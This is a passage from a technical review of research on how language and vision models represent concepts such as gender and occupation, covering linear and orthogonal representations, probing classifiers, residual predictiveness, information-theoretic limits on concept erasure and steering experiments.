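Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a model needs to handle combinations of concepts it has rarely or never seen, such as a person lying on a cat. They require that a linear classifier for each concept, trained on only some of the combinations, identify that concept correctly in all of them and make the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. They make no assumption about how often concepts occur together.

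For concepts with two values and classifiers trained in the standard way, they prove that this is possible only if each image's vector is a sum of one vector per concept and different concepts have orthogonal directions.

In the four-word model, where the two concept directions are 45 degrees apart, a gender classifier trained on everyone except male nurses labels the male nurse a woman. Standard training places the boundary as far as possible from both groups, which here means halfway between the male carpenter at (0, 0) and the female carpenter at (1, 0). The male nurse, at (1, 1), is on the female side. If the four vectors instead formed a square aligned with the two concepts, the same training would label him correctly.

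Angles matter for training this classifier, although they don't for predicting words. The training uses ordinary distances, so a change of coordinates that doesn't affect a language model's predictions can still change what the classifier learns.

Uselis and colleagues then tested existing vision models, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, on image sets that contain every combination of values for several concepts. A sum of one vector per concept value explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the models' vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions of different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12. In an untrained network it was 0.32, so training had brought the directions closer to right angles. The models whose vectors were closest to such sums also did best on unseen combinations.

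The researchers controlled the test images but not these models' training images, so the results don't show how a particular correlation in training affects the angles.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* tests whether a concept keeps its direction when the type of image changes. Its images show the numbers 2 and 3 as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres, with 100 images for each number in each type. Number and image type are therefore separable, and in this collection they are also independent.

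Neither property guaranteed a common direction. Across 46 vision models, the step from 2 to 3 had a consistent direction within every image type, but a direction found in one type worked better than chance in another in only 46.9% of tests. For all ten concepts, the figures were 99.1% within a type and 52.2% across types. The direction from dog to horse carried over to other types in 99.3% of tests, compared with 18.3% for the direction from dry to wet.

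An overlap can be above chance and still be weak. In a CLIP model, the number direction carried over between all four image types, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a type. Some of the mismatch could come from how the images were paired. Photographs of two and three fingers always differ in more than the number, so the researchers paired images whose vectors were close together.

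### Gender and income in biographies

Goyal and colleagues took real biographies and sorted the occupations into high, medium and low income. They then simulated a model's answers to whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The simulated answer is usually yes for doctors and lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For medium-income jobs such as nurse or accountant, the answer is yes more often for men than for women.

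This produces four classes of behaviour. The task is to recover gender and income level from a language model's internal vectors using only these classes, with no labels for either concept. The method compresses each vector into two numbers that predict the class. It also requires that, for any two classes, some pair of biographies differ in only one of the two numbers. For instance, changing a man to a woman in a medium-income job changes the behaviour but not the income level. The method does not require gender and income to be independent.

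On vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the two numbers scored 0.86 out of 1 for disentanglement. Without the requirement about pairs, they scored 0.05. As with height and foot length, each number then mixed the two concepts, but gender and income were still fairly easy to predict from both numbers together (0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for the full method). Goyal and colleagues prove that predicting behaviour alone can't determine which axes are correct.

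The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into thousands of features. The best pair of features reached 0.76, even though they used the gender and income labels to choose it.

The result shows that a method can separate gender and income level in a language model's vectors without labels for either. It is less informative about strong correlations, because grouping nurses with accountants probably weakens the link between gender and job. The experiment also simulated the behaviour, so it doesn't show that Llama itself uses the two concepts separately when it answers such questions.

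## Gender and occupation inside language models

Labour statistics and word counts can show that gender and occupation are correlated. A model's output can show that the model uses the correlation, for example by calling a nurse "she" when the prompt doesn't mention the nurse's gender. Entanglement is harder to establish, because a model that represents the two concepts separately can still use one to predict the other.

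### Jobs on a gender axis

Researchers first looked for gender stereotypes in the fixed word vectors of word2vec and similar methods. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trace this work to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 took word pairs such as "she" and "he" and subtracted one vector from the other. They used the main axis of these differences as a gender direction and scored other words by their position along it. The vectors reproduced stereotypes such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". A year later, Caliskan and colleagues found that groups of job words, such as "programmer" and "engineer" versus "nurse" and "librarian", differed in how strongly they were associated with gendered words.

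These results show that the vectors had absorbed a correlation from text. Removing the gender direction doesn't remove the association. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" afterwards. The results can't show entanglement, because "nurse" has the same vector whether the nurse is a man or a woman, so there is no separate vector for a male nurse. Newer language models compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word, so researchers can compare the vectors for the same person described with and without a job.

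### First names in four models

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) does this with first names in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

To find a gender direction, they started from nine word pairs, such as "she" and "he". They collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, then copied each sentence with the word swapped for its partner. Both words in a pair appear in the same 6,000 contexts, so the difference between their average vectors can't come from men and women appearing in different kinds of sentences. The main axis of these differences accounted for 32% to 42% of their variation, compared with 18% for a set of random word pairs in Llama.

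This axis differs from the concept direction in the theorems. It comes from words in context rather than from unembedding vectors, and the researchers measured positions along it with the ordinary dot product.

They then put 470 American first names, ranging from almost always male to almost always female, into the same set of sentences. In Llama, a classifier given only a name's position on the axis identified the name's usual gender 75% of the time, as often as one given the whole vector. The classifier given only the position was less accurate in Mistral (68% against 74%) and more accurate in the other two models.

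The researchers also asked each model directly whether a person with the name was male or female. The table shows how well the position and the answer correlate with the real share of women among people with that name. (For this comparison they sorted the names into ten groups by that share and spaced the groups evenly.)

| Model | Position on the gender axis | Probability of answering "female" |
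|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.44 | 0.85 |

The answers track the real shares more closely than the positions do, most clearly in Mistral. Position accounts for only 16% of the variation in the shares in Mistral (a correlation of 0.40, squared), yet its answers are the most accurate of the four models. Mistral must therefore get much of its information about a name's gender from somewhere other than this axis. A change in position is evidence about how a model represents gender, but the axis doesn't capture everything the model has learned about gender.

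### Inference or a shared axis?

An and colleagues next added a job, as in "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They used 28 occupations from a collection of online biographies, in which 91% of the nurses and 21% of the comedians are women. They compared the name's vector at its first mention, before the job, with its vector at its second mention, after the job. As a baseline, they used the word "person" in place of a job.

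In all four models, a job moved names towards the female end of the axis if mostly women do it, and towards the male end if mostly men do. The probability of the answer "female" changed in the same way. In every model except OLMo, this probability changed less for clearly male or female names than for ambiguous ones.

The shift shows that the models use the correlation between gender and occupation. It doesn't show that they entangle the two, because someone who keeps the concepts perfectly separate should also change their estimate. Suppose that men and women are equally common overall, and that among people of the same gender, a name says nothing about the job. Learning that someone is a nurse then multiplies the odds that they are a woman by 10 (91% to 9%), and learning that they are a comedian divides the odds by 3.7. For three kinds of name, the probability of a woman becomes:

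| Women among people with the name | If a nurse | If a comedian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 91% | 21% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 96% |

A model with one shared axis, on which the word "nurse" itself counts as somewhat female, produces exactly the same table. In this model, whatever the name, "nurse" adds 2.3 to the log odds of a woman, which multiplies the odds by 10, and "comedian" subtracts 1.3, which divides them by 3.7.

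In the table, a job barely affects a name like Mary, whose gender is already clear, even when the model adds the same constant to the log odds for every name. A language model that shows this pattern is therefore not necessarily reasoning sensibly. Near 0% and 100%, even a large change in log odds makes little difference to the probability. This could also explain why OLMo was an exception, since its answers stayed well away from 0% and 100% even for clearly gendered names.

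A better test states the gender and then varies the job, as in "Robin is a woman. Robin is a carpenter." If the model uses the job only as evidence of gender, the job should have no effect once the text has stated the gender. If gender and occupation share an axis, "carpenter" would still shift the representation towards the male end. The test needs all four combinations of two genders and two jobs, and it should measure log odds or positions on the axis, because probabilities could hide the effect. A small remaining shift would be hard to interpret, since a model using the job only as evidence might still allow for a mistake in the text. But if the job regularly outweighed the stated gender, inference from job to gender could hardly explain it.

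An extreme version of the shared-axis idea is also easy to test. Suppose a model represents gender and occupation with only a single score, and being a woman and being a nurse each add 2 to it. A female carpenter and a male nurse would then both score 2, and the model couldn't distinguish them.

### When the text states the gender

The extreme version fails this check. Gadhia and colleagues, who studied the OLMo 3 stories about nurses and carpenters discussed earlier, also generated 9,600 stories with the gender stated in the prompt. These covered 15 jobs, with as many women as men in each. A classifier found the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories, no clear gender in 4.0% and the other gender in 5.5%.

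A model that ignored the stated gender could have matched it in at most half of these stories. Even if every story with the wrong gender was about someone in a job atypical of their gender, such as a female carpenter, only 11% of the stories about such people would have the wrong gender. OLMo 3 can therefore combine either gender with these jobs when it writes. The job could still have a smaller effect on the model's internal vectors.

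Klein and colleagues looked for such an effect in a small Dutch model that they trained from scratch on 508 books. To find a gender direction, they trained a linear classifier on gendered words such as "king" and "queen". The classifier was right about 92% of the time on words outside its training set. They then gave the model sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") and measured the position of the job word along that direction.

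The position matched the stated gender in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype, but only 43.7% of those that went against it. This looks like strong evidence for a shared axis. But many Dutch job titles have a separate female form, and a breakdown of the results suggests a different explanation. For the unmarked forms, which can refer to either gender, the published accuracies imply the following:

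| Job, in its unmarked form | Classified as male after "the man" | Classified as male after "the woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that mostly men do | 93% | 91% |
| Jobs that mostly women do | 40% | 40% |

The subject's gender made almost no difference to the position of the job word's vector. If the vector combined the person's gender with the job's typical gender, both should have affected its position. The position seems to depend only on the job word, much like the fixed vectors of word2vec. The model could still represent the woman's gender in the vector for "vrouw" and use it to predict a later pronoun. Klein and colleagues note that they measured only what a linear classifier can extract from the vectors, not how the model performs on any task.

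Their result shows that this small model doesn't reliably carry the stated gender over to the job word. Part of the reason may be that unmarked job titles in Dutch were historically male. For women in male-dominated jobs, the position matched the stated gender 83% of the time when the job title had a female ending and 9% when it didn't.

The same test on larger models would need to measure the person's gender where the model uses it, such as just before a pronoun. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports an edit that made a model rely much less on job stereotypes while preserving the gender expressed by words such as "waitress", which is some evidence that the two kinds of information can be separated.

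### Names that change the predicted job

An and colleagues also tested the other direction, whether a name affects the occupation a model predicts. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half of them about women, and removed names and gendered pronouns. They then inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation. Because every name appeared with the same biographies, gender and occupation were independent in this test, and any association in the answers had to come from the model.

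One biography, with the correct label "pastor", described an author of Christian devotional books for sports fans. Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. Across all the biographies of pastors, the correlation between how female a name was and how often Llama answered correctly was −0.55. For dietitians it was 0.68. These correlations measure how consistent the effect is, not how large, so names could change accuracy by only a few percentage points and still give a correlation of 0.68.

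To see whether the gender axis could explain this bias, the researchers calculated a second number for each occupation, which measures how closely a name's position on the axis tracks the probability the model gives to the correct job. They then ranked the occupations by each number. The two rankings correlated at 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi.

The match is imperfect, especially in Llama:

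| Occupation, in Llama | Female names and correct answers | Position on the axis and probability of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

For nurses, the answers were clearly biased but the axis showed little bias, while for professors the axis showed clear bias and the answers showed little. An and colleagues conclude that the axis is not yet a reliable way to detect bias. The axis matched the answers more closely in OLMo and Phi, but the biases in those models were weaker, with no correlation beyond about 0.3 in either direction.

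The experiment shows that the models use gender, or something correlated with it, to predict jobs. The qualification is needed because names also differ in how common they are and in the ethnic groups they suggest. The experiment doesn't show that the position on the axis causes the predictions, because the researchers never changed that position. It also doesn't show that gender and occupation are entangled, since a model with separate representations could also apply what it has learned about dietitians in cases where that knowledge doesn't help.

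A model can also use the correlation between gender and occupation without matching its real-world strength. Gadhia and colleagues compared American labour statistics with stories OLMo 3 wrote from prompts that left the character's gender open. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the characters than of the workforce. Each stage of training after the first raised the odds of a female character, to 2.3, 2.8 and finally 3.1 times those of the initial model, but the stereotypes persisted. Multiplying the odds by 3.1 for every job would produce more female carpenters, but the ratio between the odds for nurses and for carpenters would stay the same.

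The effect of gender also depends on the task. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) asked models to write emails, job applications and resignation letters, varying the name for the signature and the phrasing of the request. Phrasing more common among women, such as "maybe we could", led to simpler and less formal text, but the gender of the name had no significant effect.

A probe on Llama-3.2-3B could nevertheless identify the name's gender 72% of the time and the gendered phrasing 99% of the time. Both were easiest to read at the same layer. The paper's abstract places them in the "same representational space", while its main text describes them as largely orthogonal. These descriptions are compatible if "space" means the layer, since a layer with 3,072 dimensions can contain many orthogonal directions. But the researchers inferred the orthogonality from how little the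 two cues interacted, and did not report the angle between their directions. The tests of the responses used GPT-4 by default, so they don't directly show that Llama represented the name's gender without using it.

### Expertise that the output doesn't show

A model's internal vectors might differ between groups even if its output shows no bias. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested this for expertise, a concept close to occupation, in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

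They built an expertise vector by averaging the models' internal vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then posed 2,000 work-related questions from 20 professions and added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The user's expertise score is the position of the resulting internal vector along the expertise vector. They also calculated the reading level of the answers to measure the models' behaviour.

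The scores were higher for adults than for children, and higher for people whose job matched the question. But they also varied with traits that should be irrelevant. Gemma-2-2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level changed with income but hardly changed with gender or race.

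Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases in a model's representations, but their evidence for gender and race is less clear than this suggests. They report no significant differences between gender or race groups in the caption of their main chart, yet describe significant gaps within particular professions in the text. Income produced differences in the answers as well as the representations, so it isn't an example of a hidden bias.

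In a second task, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. The researchers used 111 résumés, each with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They also added the expertise vector to the models' internal vectors, or subtracted it, and this changed the share of applicants hired:

| Model | Expertise subtracted | No change | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
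| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Changing the expertise vector can therefore change a model's decisions, but the vector may not explain the decisions the model makes without intervention. In Llama, rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by gender or race. The paper's main text says that the internal signals did differ between groups, but its appendix reports no significant differences in them. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.11 to 0.16 higher for men's names than for women's. This isn't negligible next to the 0.23 gap between accepted and rejected applicants, but the other two models showed no consistent advantage for men. Because each résumé appeared under all four kinds of name, comparing scores résumé by résumé could detect smaller differences than comparing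 group averages.

As with the first names, even a reliable difference in scores wouldn't show whether a model uses a trait such as income as evidence of expertise when it has little else to go on, or whether the trait shifts the score whatever else the text says. Adding the user's profession partly tests this. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, a relevant profession usually narrowed the gaps between groups, as one would expect if the models were filling in missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, it often widened them. However, a developer can still be a beginner, so stating a profession doesn't settle someone's expertise the way "Robin is a woman" settles Robin's gender.

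## What it shows when a probe predicts one concept from another

A common test for entanglement is to remove the gender direction from a model's vectors and train a new probe to predict gender from what is left. Another is to predict gender from the part of the vector that carries occupation. Accuracy above chance in either test is called *residual predictiveness*. Even a model that separates gender and occupation perfectly can produce it, so it does not prove entanglement.

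### The information floor

Suppose a model stores gender on one direction and occupation on another, and someone removes the gender direction completely. The vectors then contain only the occupation. In the first example of nurses and carpenters, the two stereotypical combinations each made up 40% of mentions and the other two 10% each, so a probe that guesses gender from occupation alone is still right 80% of the time.

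The same point can be made in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a question with two equally likely answers, such as a person's gender in this example. Once we know that the person is a nurse, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

It is the same for carpenters. Occupation therefore provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about gender, which is the *mutual information* between the two concepts.

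According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about anything else. If we can work out the occupation from a vector, then the vector contains at least as much information about gender as the occupation does:

I(vector; gender) ≥ I(occupation; gender) = 0.28 bits

No method can reduce accuracy below this floor while leaving occupation fully readable. So we should expect 80% accuracy after removing gender even from a model with no entanglement.

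The floor depends on the texts, not on the model. In the online biographies that An and colleagues used, 91% of nurses and 21% of comedians are women. In a sample with equal numbers of nurses and comedians, the floor is 85%. If each job had as many men as women, it would be 50%.

Conversely, a vector that contains no information about gender can't fully reveal the occupation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that such a vector can keep at most as much information about the original vector as remains uncertain once the gender is known. If the original vector held only gender and occupation, that limit is 0.72 bits, less than the 1 bit needed to identify the occupation.

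*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a similar limit for error rates. In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, but a classifier whose guesses are independent of gender must label the same share of each group as nurses. If it labels half of each group as nurses, it is wrong about at least 30% of the women and 30% of the men. Whatever share it labels as nurses, the two error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points, so accuracy can't exceed 70% when there are as many women as men.

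Even reaching 70% accuracy requires deliberately scrambling the labels, for example by relabeling three in eight female nurses as carpenters and three in eight male carpenters as nurses. The labels then contain no information about gender, but 30% of them are wrong. So if a model's vectors showed no residual predictiveness on this data, that would be because they represented occupation badly.

### What a trained probe relies on

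The floor concerns the best possible probe, but a trained probe may also rely on occupation when it doesn't need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even if the concept's own coordinates are enough to classify every training example correctly.

For example, suppose each vector has one coordinate for gender and one for job. The gender coordinate is larger for female carpenters and male nurses because writers tend to mention a gender that readers might not expect, as Reddit users do with "male nurse".

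| Person | Gender coordinate | Job coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Female carpenter | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Male carpenter | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sign of the gender coordinate is enough to classify everyone, but a standard probe is trained to maximize the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. A boundary based on gender alone is 1 away from the nearest examples, while one based on the sum of the two coordinates is 1.41 away from all four. The probe therefore weights job and gender equally, even though using job doesn't improve its accuracy.

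Removing this probe's direction would not remove gender. It would leave the difference between the two coordinates, which is 4 for female carpenters, −4 for male nurses and 0 for everyone else. Gender would still be obvious for people who don't fit the stereotype, but both gender and job would be lost for those who do. If a second probe can predict gender from the remaining vectors, the first probe found the wrong direction.

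Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how well a probe can perform without the concept itself. They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of objects, such as horses, from the internal vectors of an image classifier. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other images without the object.

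The second probes were trained without any examples of their object, but they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. That is probably right, but a probe could also give false alarms on things that share real features with the object. For example, a probe trained on cows may respond to horses because both animals have four legs and a long face, and not only because both stand in fields.

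Moderate correlations between concepts don't always make probes worse at recovering them. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often certain values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Their probes on two small language models recovered the concepts equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. The correlation between gender and job in the nurses example is 0.6.

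### Testing on balanced data

The floor comes from the correlation between gender and job in the data, so it disappears if all four combinations of gender and job are equally common in the test set. A probe that relies only on the job is then right only about people who fit the stereotype. They make up half the test set, so the probe's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

One can build a balanced test set by discarding typical examples. Out of 1,000 mentions of nurses and carpenters, this would leave 400, with 100 for each combination of gender and occupation. One can also write new sentences for the rare combinations. But discarding examples can't balance a dataset that contains only female nurses and male carpenters. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

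Kumar and colleagues encountered the ambiguity that this test resolves. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and penalised it if a probe could detect a negation such as "nobody" or "never" in the sentence. Negations were correlated with contradictions in their data. The probe's accuracy fell, but only to a level that depended on this correlation.

Accuracy at the floor is consistent with the complete removal of negation but doesn't prove it. One would expect that accuracy from a model that had lost all trace of negation but could still recognise contradictions. This model also scored at the floor, yet its errors on the rare combinations showed that it still relied on negations. The researchers recommend testing on the rare combinations separately, because a classifier that relies on the wrong concept does badly there.

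*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* includes a recent example of a balanced test. The researchers varied how strongly being a professor was correlated with being a man in a set of training biographies. They then removed gender from a model's vectors and trained a new classifier to recognise professors. They tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were uncorrelated, and also reported its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. They used the test to measure how much information about profession survived, but the same design can measure how much information about gender remains.

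The choice of training data also matters. Suppose the vectors still contain a weak copy of gender, which is right 70% of the time whatever the job. In the original data, being a nurse is 4 to 1 evidence that the person is a woman, while the copy is only 7 to 3 evidence for the gender it indicates. The best guess therefore always follows the job, and the copy never changes the prediction of a probe trained on this data. The probe's accuracy on balanced data is 50%, even though the vectors still contain information about gender. A probe trained on balanced data would use the copy and be right 70% of the time.

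The table shows the accuracy of the best possible probe for gender in four cases:

| What the vector contains | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced data | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only occupation | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Occupation and a weak copy of gender | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| A single score to which "woman" and "nurse" each add 1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
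| Occupation and a full copy of gender | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the accuracy in the last column is above 50%, the correlation between gender and job can't be the whole explanation. There are three main alternatives.

The model may hold a second copy of gender outside the direction that was removed. This is quite plausible for real models. In the study of first names, Mistral's answers about gender were much more accurate than one would expect from its gender axis alone. A second copy should change when someone changes only "he" to "she" in the text. If it is separate from occupation, a gender probe trained only on nurses should also work on carpenters.

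A third attribute may be correlated with gender within each job. For example, the women in the texts might be younger than the men, among both nurses and carpenters. Balancing gender and job doesn't remove this correlation. But swapping the pronouns doesn't change a stated age, so a probe that relies on age shouldn't respond to the swap. One could also balance age, which would require examples of eight combinations instead of four.

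Finally, the model may really have entangled the concepts, as in the third row of the table. It then represents both with the single shared score described earlier, which is the same for female carpenters and male nurses. The probe can't tell those two groups apart, but it classifies the other two correctly.

But an accuracy of 75% doesn't establish this. In the example of height and foot length, each latent mixed the two factors, but a combination of both latents could still change one factor alone. If a probe reads only one part of a vector, another part may still make the separation possible.

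### When a probe finds nothing

Conversely, a probe can fail to predict one concept from another even though the two are not separate. Suppose a model has no coordinate for gender. It stores the job as 1 for a nurse and −1 for a carpenter, and a second number that is 1 if the person fits the job's gender stereotype and −1 if not. The product of the two is 1 for women and −1 for men, so the model can still compute gender.

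On balanced data, neither number predicts gender better than chance, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression gives both a weight of zero. But an edit that changes only the job coordinate turns a female nurse into a male carpenter. The information about gender is in the interaction between the two numbers, which a linear probe can't detect.

Something similar can happen on the original data. Let gender be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, let the job be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a carpenter, and suppose that the vector contains only the number

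job − 0.6 × gender

This is 0.4 for a female nurse, 1.6 for a male nurse, −1.6 for a female carpenter and −0.4 for a male carpenter. With the original frequencies, its average is zero for both women and men, so its covariance with gender is zero and a logistic-regression probe again finds nothing.

But the four values are all different, so the number determines the gender exactly. The sign reveals the job, so even guessing "woman" whenever the number is positive is right 80% of the time, as the floor requires. This matters in practice because several methods for removing a concept are designed to produce this kind of zero covariance.

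Side effects that don't involve interactions can also occur when a probe for one concept predicts almost nothing about another. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, probes for one concept performed at chance on the others, and most of the features the researchers found with sparse autoencoders predicted only one concept. Yet changing a single feature often shifted several concepts. Changing two features at once produced the sum of their separate effects, so interactions couldn't explain the shifts.

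### Gender in debiased word vectors

The best-known case of residual predictiveness comes from the fixed word vectors of word2vec and GloVe. By 2019, two prominent methods existed for "debiasing" them. One removed the gender direction from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. The other trained the vectors to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

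In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiasing had removed gender from word vectors. They excluded words such as "mother" and "queen" and labelled the remaining words by their position between "he" and "she" in ordinary vectors. They then took the 500 words that leaned most towards each side and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters, without access to the labels.

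They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on another 4,000. The results for both methods were:

| Agreement with the original labels | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters, last coordinate dropped | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, gender direction removed | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, last coordinate dropped | 98.65% | 96.53% |

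Job titles showed the same pattern. Removing the gender direction lowered the correlation between a job's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words among its closest neighbours from 0.75 to 0.61. Women's first names also remained more closely associated with family words, and men's with career words.

The labels in this experiment record only whether a word's vector used to be closer to "she" or to "he", so even a word with no gender, such as "diets", gets a label. The paper's examples of strongly leaning words suggest that the labels largely follow topics. "Breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew" are on the female side, and "teammates", "rookie" and "knee surgery" are on the male side. A classifier that recognises sports terms will label many of the male-leaning words correctly without any information about gender.

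The simplest explanation for most of the result is therefore that topic correlates with gender. Assuming equal numbers of words and equal error rates for both genders, topic would need a correlation of 0.78 with the gender labels to explain an accuracy of 88.88% on its own. That is high, but the experiment used the words with the strongest gender lean, which are probably linked to topic especially strongly.

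There may also be a second copy of gender, particularly with the method that dropped the last coordinate. Its classifier was almost as accurate afterwards as before, possibly because much of the gender information had never moved to that coordinate. One could distinguish the explanations by testing words from a single topic, such as sport, with equal numbers leaning male and female. If the classifier still worked, topic couldn't be the whole explanation.

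These results don't require entanglement, but the leftover associations could still do harm. Gonen and Goldberg worried about résumé-screening software that learns to prefer words associated with men. Such software could disadvantage women even if its vectors stored gender and topic along separate directions.

### French and Spanish contexts

Park and colleagues report a case where one concept's direction did not predict another concept. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia, each ending just before a word such as "musique" or "música". They measured where LLaMA-2's embedding vectors fell along two directions computed from word pairs.

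The French⇒Spanish direction separated the two languages, as expected from Theorem 2.2. The male⇒female direction had no predictive power. This fits the researchers' claim that directions from word pairs, unlike trained probes, are unaffected by correlated concepts.

But it is a weak test of that claim, because nothing indicates that gender and language were correlated in these contexts. If similar shares of the French and Spanish passages are about men, even a perfect reading of gender can't reveal the language. If 70% of the French passages and 30% of the Spanish ones were about men, a perfect reading of gender would identify the language 70% of the time. The male⇒female direction would then predict language even if it didn't represent language at all.

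The result does show that the male⇒female direction has no large language component, since such a component would have shifted all the Spanish readings relative to the French ones. This is informative because some directions for unrelated pairs of languages or concepts fail this test. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction separated French from Spanish passages in *When Language Representations Interact*.

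One could compare the two kinds of direction by training a probe for gender on passages in which gender and language are correlated, then testing both the probe and the direction from word pairs on balanced passages. The argument by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the trained probe could do worse. However, word pairs don't guarantee a clean direction either, because a list of pairs can contain correlations of its own, as the capitalized German nouns showed.

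### Recombining the parts of a vector

Balanced texts are hard to find for some concepts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* proposes removing the correlation from the vectors instead.

The paper motivates this with a tiny language in which the verb is "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time, so that "go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. Suppose that the model has one direction for number and another for the choice of verb. Removing exactly the right direction for number leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the choice of verb still reveals it. Removing that information requires deleting the choice of verb too. A method designed to remove all information about number would therefore destroy most of the vector instead of finding the right direction.

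To solve this, the researchers split each vector into the part along the proposed concept direction and the remainder, and combine parts from different contexts at random. The number part of one sentence can then appear with the verb part of another. In the nurse and carpenter example, the same procedure would make each combination of gender and job equally common.

The model predicts the next word from each recombined vector, and the researchers measure how much information the remainder contains about that word's grammatical number. If they have the right direction, it contains none. They also check that the concept part contains all the information about number and nothing else about the next word, and that the remainder contains everything else. The test doesn't use a trained probe, which could pick up the wrong feature.

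For English verbs in GPT-2, removing the best available direction eliminated 69% of the information about number by the ordinary measure and 78% by the new one. Correlation with other features accounts for roughly 9 of the 31 percentage points that seemed to remain. For LLaMA-2, the figures were 75% and 76%, so correlation explains almost none of the remainder. The two measures differed more for some opinions in restaurant reviews. In one case the ordinary measure gave 27% and the new one 74%, and in another they gave 97% and 84%.

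The researchers can't tell whether the remaining information is due to a poorly chosen direction or to a concept that isn't stored along a line. They found their directions by applying a standard removal method to the original, correlated data, because optimising the new measure directly would take too much computation. Recombined vectors may also be unlike any the model computes from real text, so its predictions from them may not be typical.

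In GPT-2, the number direction alone provided 52% of the original information about verb number, and the remainder alone provided 22%. Neither part alone provided the other 26%. Some of that may have been lost in the recombination, but some may be in the interaction between the two parts, which testing each part separately would miss.

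## Experiments that change one concept and watch the other

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain information about gender. A more direct test of separability is to change the model's representation of gender and check whether the language, spelling or occupation stays the same.

### "King", "queen" and "King"

Park and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA-2 by adding the male⇒female steering vector, at increasing strengths, to the embedding vectors of 15 contexts. According to Theorem 2.5, this should change gender without changing any causally separable concept.

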